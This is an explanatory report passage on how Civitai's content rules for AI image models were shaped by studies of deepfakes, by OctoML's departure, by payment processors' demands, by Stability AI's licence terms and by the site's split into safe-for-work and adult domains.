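Vetting uploaded models would help, but Civitai would also have to check the images its generator produces, because models not designed for NSFW content can still produce it. Wei and colleagues found that such models produced 37% of the NSFW images in their data. OctoML had seen a more serious case, when a popular "safe for work" model produced the images that alarmed Moreau.

Portnoff and Simpson's October 2025 report contains the latest known figures for Civitai. Thorn has since moved to annual reporting for companies that choose to take part.

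### Outside evidence on deepfakes

Independent researchers have studied deepfakes on Civitai more closely than child safety. Two of the main studies, one counting models and the other bounties, cover the year after OctoML left. The researchers had no access to the generator's logs, and neither study measures whether the December 2023 safeguards reduced CSAM.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that Civitai had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", with a total of 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Members uploaded almost 2,400 more in December 2024 alone, a year after Civitai began blocking celebrities' names in its generator. The researchers also labelled by hand some 15,000 popular models from Civitai and Hugging Face, another model-sharing site. Of the 2,083 that imitated real people, 96% imitated women.

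About 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% were tagged "nude", but these numbers do not show how many sexual images people made. Uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags, because Civitai then accepted models of real people without their consent as long as the sample images were not sexual. Civitai banned all models of real people in 2025.

Hawkins and colleagues found no models meant for photorealistic images of minors, and concluded that Civitai appeared to enforce its rule against them well. They relied on the models' names, tags and descriptions and, for ethical reasons, generated no images. Civitai told Thorn that by January 2025 it had removed 183 models optimised to produce CSAM. People had evidently been uploading such models, and the removals may partly explain why the study found none in the public listings.

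Ghosh and colleagues tested enforcement more directly by examining 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. They classified the bounties using Civitai's own image ratings and a language model, and checked suspected deepfakes by hand. NSFW requests made up 48% of the total, and more than half in every week of September 2024. The researchers confirmed 323 requests for deepfakes, of which 289 targeted women and only 24 were openly NSFW. The last figure is probably an undercount, because the language model saw only the title and description of bounties with explicit pictures.

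Civitai was supposed to show a notice on bounties requesting real people's likenesses, stating that only safe-for-work (SFW) images were allowed and offering the person a way to have the bounty removed. The notice appeared on 85.6% of SFW deepfake bounties but on only 14 of the 24 NSFW ones (58.3%), a sample too small to establish the true rate of enforcement. In August 2024, Civitai banned all bounties for real people's likenesses. Ghosh and colleagues found that such bounties continued after the ban, and that both SFW and NSFW examples were still on the site when they wrote their paper.

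## How much control do outside suppliers have over what Civitai allows?

After OctoML left, Civitai found another supplier and continued to allow adult content. Payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for merchants, were much harder to replace. Since 2025, their demands have led Civitai to ban several kinds of content and, apparently, to split into two websites.

### The replacement of OctoML

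Civitai treated the filter as a mistake by OctoML. 404 Media reported that the error message included the question "Is this a mistake?" and a link to OctoML's contact form. On a page explaining the block, Civitai said it was looking for "another provider who believes in the open source way" and would have generation "back in full force shortly". On 9 December 2023, it added that it had found a potential partner and that NSFW generation "could be back as soon as tomorrow".

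There is no public record of who that partner was, whether the deal went through or when adult generation resumed. It had resumed by 2025, when Civitai was still setting prices for it. Losing OctoML did not reduce use of the generator for long. According to figures Civitai later gave Thorn, it was about as busy from April 2024 onwards as in December 2023.

OctoML was replaceable because Civitai already had the users and the model files, and other companies could rent out computers to run the models. Civitai has advertised for such companies through its *Diffusion Partner Program*, which invites image-generation services to apply for a "Run Now" link on its model pages. The link sends users to the outside service with the chosen model loaded.

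OctoML could use a filter to block pictures without Civitai's agreement, but Civitai never adopted the filter as its own rule. Civitai introduced its own safeguards on the day 404 Media published its story, before OctoML's filter. Press coverage therefore explains the safeguards better, although OctoML may have asked for them privately.

### The payment processors' demands

Changing payment processors also looked easy at first. In August 2024, Civitai announced that it had moved to a new processor, Paddle, and mentioned no new content rules (*Paddle*, 2024). Civitai dropped Link, Stripe's payment service, so the previous processor was probably Stripe. Civitai also banned bounties for real people's likenesses that month, but there is no public evidence that the two decisions were connected.

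According to Civitai (2025), payment processors gave it an ultimatum in January 2025: "Remove NSFW entirely or lose the ability to process payments." Civitai refused but made smaller concessions. In April it banned content depicting incest, self-harm and fetishes involving bodily excretions, as 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped members from earning money on content that shows real people and made that content harder to find.

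Civitai wrote in *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) that it put the processors' new categories into effect within hours, using software from Moonbounce that let its staff rewrite a policy and test it on hundreds of images. In 2025, however, it had still only promised to run child-safety tests on uploaded models. Those tests need far more computing, but the processors had also threatened Civitai's income, which Thorn could not do.

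The concessions did not keep Civitai's card processor. On 20 May, Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that the processor, which it did not name, would leave that Friday. The processor left a day early, on Thursday 22 May, without warning, and users could no longer buy Buzz or start memberships by card. LA Weekly attributed the decision to the processor's discomfort with AI-generated pornography.

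Some users asked why Civitai did not reverse the April bans, since the bans had failed. Civitai replied that specialist processors, which take on merchants that others consider too risky, had required the bans before they would begin talks. Civitai was therefore changing its rules to satisfy companies that had not yet agreed to serve it.

Civitai had promised that card payments would return in June. Instead it relied for almost five months on gift cards, cryptocurrency and ZKP2P, a service for buying cryptocurrency through ordinary payment apps. The number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. The loss of card payments may not explain the whole drop, because Civitai had urged users to stock up on Buzz and buy annual memberships before the cut-off. The figures also don't show how much revenue fell. Still, most companies would have to change how they operate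 if they lost half their paying customers.

Nearly all of this comes from Civitai, which had an obvious reason to blame someone else for unpopular rules. The payment processors might describe events differently. But Civitai did lose card payments, and it would have had little reason to invent a demand and then suffer for refusing it.

### The ban on real people's likenesses

On the day the processor left, Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image depicting a real person, "regardless of context or rating". The ban even covered fan art of Indiana Jones that looked like Harrison Ford. Less than two years earlier, Civitai had defended a Tom Cruise model as a legitimate use of its bounties.

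Civitai said that specialist payment partners required the ban and wanted it completed that week. It also cited the law, in particular the US Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed three days before, and the European Union's AI Act.

The payment partners are a better explanation for the timing and breadth of the ban than the Take It Down Act or the AI Act. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not prohibit models that make non-intimate images of real people such as Harrison Ford. Civitai had also begun restricting likenesses in April, before Trump signed the act. The AI Act's main provision on deepfakes requires people to disclose them, and it did not yet apply in May 2025.

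The law and press coverage may still have mattered indirectly, by making processors nervous. 404 Media had been reporting on sexual deepfakes made with Civitai's models for almost two years. A processor reading those stories as Congress passed a law on the subject could easily have decided that the account was not worth keeping. If so, reporters and legislators helped cause the ban, but the processors decided its scope.

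Civitai responded differently to the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act, which requires websites to protect their users. In July 2025 it blocked British visitors instead of changing its rules for everyone. It could not do the same with card payments, because the processors objected to the site's content regardless of where customers lived.

The ban made moderation simpler. Enforcing the old rule about sample images gave moderators little information about what people did with a model at home. Under the new rule, they only had to decide whether a model depicted a real person, without making the harder judgements about intentions and misuse that Gorwa and Veale describe. But the ban also required removing harmless models.

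### Stability AI's new terms

Stability AI put pressure on Civitai through its acceptable use policy, which prohibited sexually explicit content from 31 July 2025. In *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), Civitai said that as a result it withdrew a group of Stability AI's models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, from its generator, along with 563 add-ons and variants. It also removed the pictures made with them that it rated R or above.

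Only Stability AI could give Civitai permission to use those models for adult content, so in that sense Civitai could not replace it. Yet the change affected fewer than 6,000 images, less than 0.02% of the number users had published in 2024 alone. Users had plenty of other models to choose from and had made little use of the 563 add-ons and variants.

The change also did not cover the Stability AI models that Civitai's users cared about most, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, probably because their older licences have a fixed list of forbidden uses. The newer licence instead requires users to follow the company's current policy. A developer that releases a model under fixed terms gives up much of its power over later users. Civitai would have faced a far harder decision if Stability AI could have applied the new policy to its older models.

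Civitai applied the policy only on its own site, even for the withdrawn add-ons. It kept them available for download, and anyone who ran them on their own computer would have to decide whether to obey Stability AI's terms.

### The split into two websites

Card payments returned in October 2025, but only for Civitai Green, a separate safe-for-work site that had started in August as a filtered view of the main site. Users could buy its own new currency, Green Buzz, by card through Stripe. The main site kept its adult content and did not take ordinary card payments.

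The absence of adult content probably did more to win over Stripe than improved moderation, which Civitai credited in its November post. The moderation may have helped, but Civitai had said in October that the processors wanted adult content removed, "not 'moderate better.'"

Card payments on Green also came with a condition for the main site. Members had been able to spend Blue Buzz, the kind they earned for free, on pictures of any sort, but from October they could spend it only on SFW pictures. Civitai called this change essential for safely bringing back cards. It also said that free Buzz let bad actors test harmful requests against its safeguards.

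In the same post, Civitai assured users that its main site's commitment to creative freedom "hasn't changed and won't change". Six months later, in April 2026, civitai.com became the safe-for-work site and mature material moved to civitai.red, largely because of pressure from payment processors, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. That explanation is a single sentence in a guide to alternative websites, but it fits well with Civitai's own account of 2025, when the processors wanted adult content removed.

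The image-generation company Sogni describes payments on civitai.red as "crypto-only" in *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026). Sogni competes with Civitai, so its description needs some caution, but Civitai was still taking cryptocurrency that autumn. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's updates, includes a September fix to the deposit screen, which had sometimes failed to show the minimum deposit. Anyone who sent less than the minimum could not get the money back, a risk that ordinary card customers do not face.

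Some restrictions remained on the adult site after the split. When Civitai updated civitai.red's terms in September 2026, it kept its bans on sexual content involving drugs or non-consent. It also kept the incest ban it had introduced for processors in 2025, but clarified that the rule covered human and humanoid characters. Civitai may want these rules itself, or may hope they will help it find a card processor. In October it began marking models on civitai.red as "SFW only" when their licences forbid mature content.

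### Does the lack of substitutes explain suppliers' leverage?

A supplier's control over what Civitai allows depends a good deal on whether Civitai can replace it. Civitai replaced OctoML and its first known payment processor without giving up adult content. It tightened its rules when it could not find a processor that would accept the existing ones.

However, the large number of payment processors gave Civitai only limited freedom, because most card payments go through Visa or Mastercard, and a processor that breaks a network's rules risks penalties or losing access. Civitai could switch processors far more easily than it could do without the networks. It said that it approached every high-risk processor that would listen and found that even these had strict requirements.

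Civitai's rival Tensor.Art ran into the same problem. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025), Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic content and models of celebrities in July 2025, and blamed requirements from card organisations. It also disabled a feature that let people import their Civitai models, which it said had drawn it into the controversy over Civitai.

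To have much control, a supplier must also provide something important to Civitai. Stability AI had exclusive control over its licences, but it could change little at Civitai because few people there used the affected models. OpenAI also had little effect when it closed the programming interface for its video model Sora 2 in 2026. Civitai had to retire Sora 2 from its generator, but it still offered many other video models.

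The customer's size may matter too. The games store itch.io hid many adult games from its listings in July 2025 after pressure from payment processors. PC Gamer's *Itch.io is actively reaching out to other payment processors* contrasts itch.io's limited ability to push back with that of Valve, the much larger company that runs the games store Steam. But Valve also removed some adult games that month, so size does not guarantee that a company can refuse.

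Even the payment processors did not get everything they wanted from Civitai. If Civitai's account is right, they demanded that it end adult content, and it refused and lost about half its buyers. Cryptocurrency was a poor substitute for cards, but it was good enough to make refusal possible.

### Where the banned models went

Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their models of real people, and many users spent it archiving the models. They had begun organising the archive on Discord earlier in May, when Civitai first indicated that more rules were coming. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face and described the archiving effort in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

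That is about one for every seven models tagged "Celebrity" in Hawkins and colleagues' count. The comparison is rough, because tags are unreliable and users may have saved other models elsewhere. A website called Civarchive also helps people find models that Civitai has deleted. According to TechTactician, Civarchive stores no files, but identifies each model by a digital fingerprint and links to outside hosts that still have a copy.

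Outside suppliers have even less control over copies on home computers. People had downloaded AI models of celebrities millions of times before the ban, and those files work without Civitai, OctoML or a payment processor.

The ban probably still did some good. An archive preserves existing models, but it does not replace a busy marketplace that rewards people for making new ones. Many people who would use a model they found on a popular website will not search an archive for it or set up software at home. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media expected the ban to "significantly hamper" the making of nonconsensual AI pornography, at least temporarily. No one is known to have measured whether it did.

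### Should suppliers make these decisions?

Suppliers have a strong claim to choose their customers. OctoML's engineers ran the machines that made the pictures, and some of them objected to what Civitai's users wanted. It would be strange to require them to continue until a court found someone guilty. A payment company that earns a fee from each sale is less closely involved, but it too can reasonably refuse to profit from abuse.

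Suppliers can act much faster than legislators. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after reports that it hosted videos of child abuse and rape, and within days Pornhub removed millions of videos from unverified uploaders. Civitai announced its likeness ban a year before the Take It Down Act's removal duties took effect. The ban also protected people who did not know that anyone had made a model of them, whom a law that relies on complaints does little to help.

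Suppliers' rules may not match the harm. The ultimatum that Civitai described concerned sexual content, not consent. If Civitai had obeyed it to the letter, it would have removed lawful drawings of invented adults, but it could have kept an innocent-looking model of a real woman's face for users to download and misuse at home. The later ban on real people's likenesses dealt with that problem much more directly, but it also removed harmless fan art. PC Gamer reported that the games hidden on itch.io included ones with "subversive, or suggestive themes" as well as pornography.

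Stabile, a spokesman for the Free Speech Coalition, an adult-industry trade association, makes a related complaint in 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non Consensual Porn*. He called it "a slap in the face" that Stripe excluded sex workers while profiting from AI platforms that exploited their images. If he is right, Stripe turned away people who had consented to appear in pornography but served businesses that used their likenesses without consent. Nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses the coalition surveyed said Stripe had banned them.

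In *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*, 404 Media criticises payment companies for suppressing lawful sexual expression, but accepts that people used some of the Civitai models to cause real harm. The case for letting suppliers intervene is strongest for CSAM and nonconsensual sexual imagery, where there are identifiable victims or clear legal prohibitions, and much weaker for legal fiction that a bank or card company merely finds embarrassing.

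Suppliers' decisions are also hard to contest. Civitai's members could read its rules, complain about them and, by October 2026, appeal against removals and account bans through a form on the site. Civitai had no similar public way to challenge its card processor's decisions, and its users had even less say. Gorwa and Veale hope that model marketplaces can become careful, fair and proportionate places to apply regulation, but that will be difficult if a payment company can overrule them in private. Processors could publish their content rules, give reasons when they drop a customer and allow an appeal before they cut off a lawful business, while keeping much of their speed.
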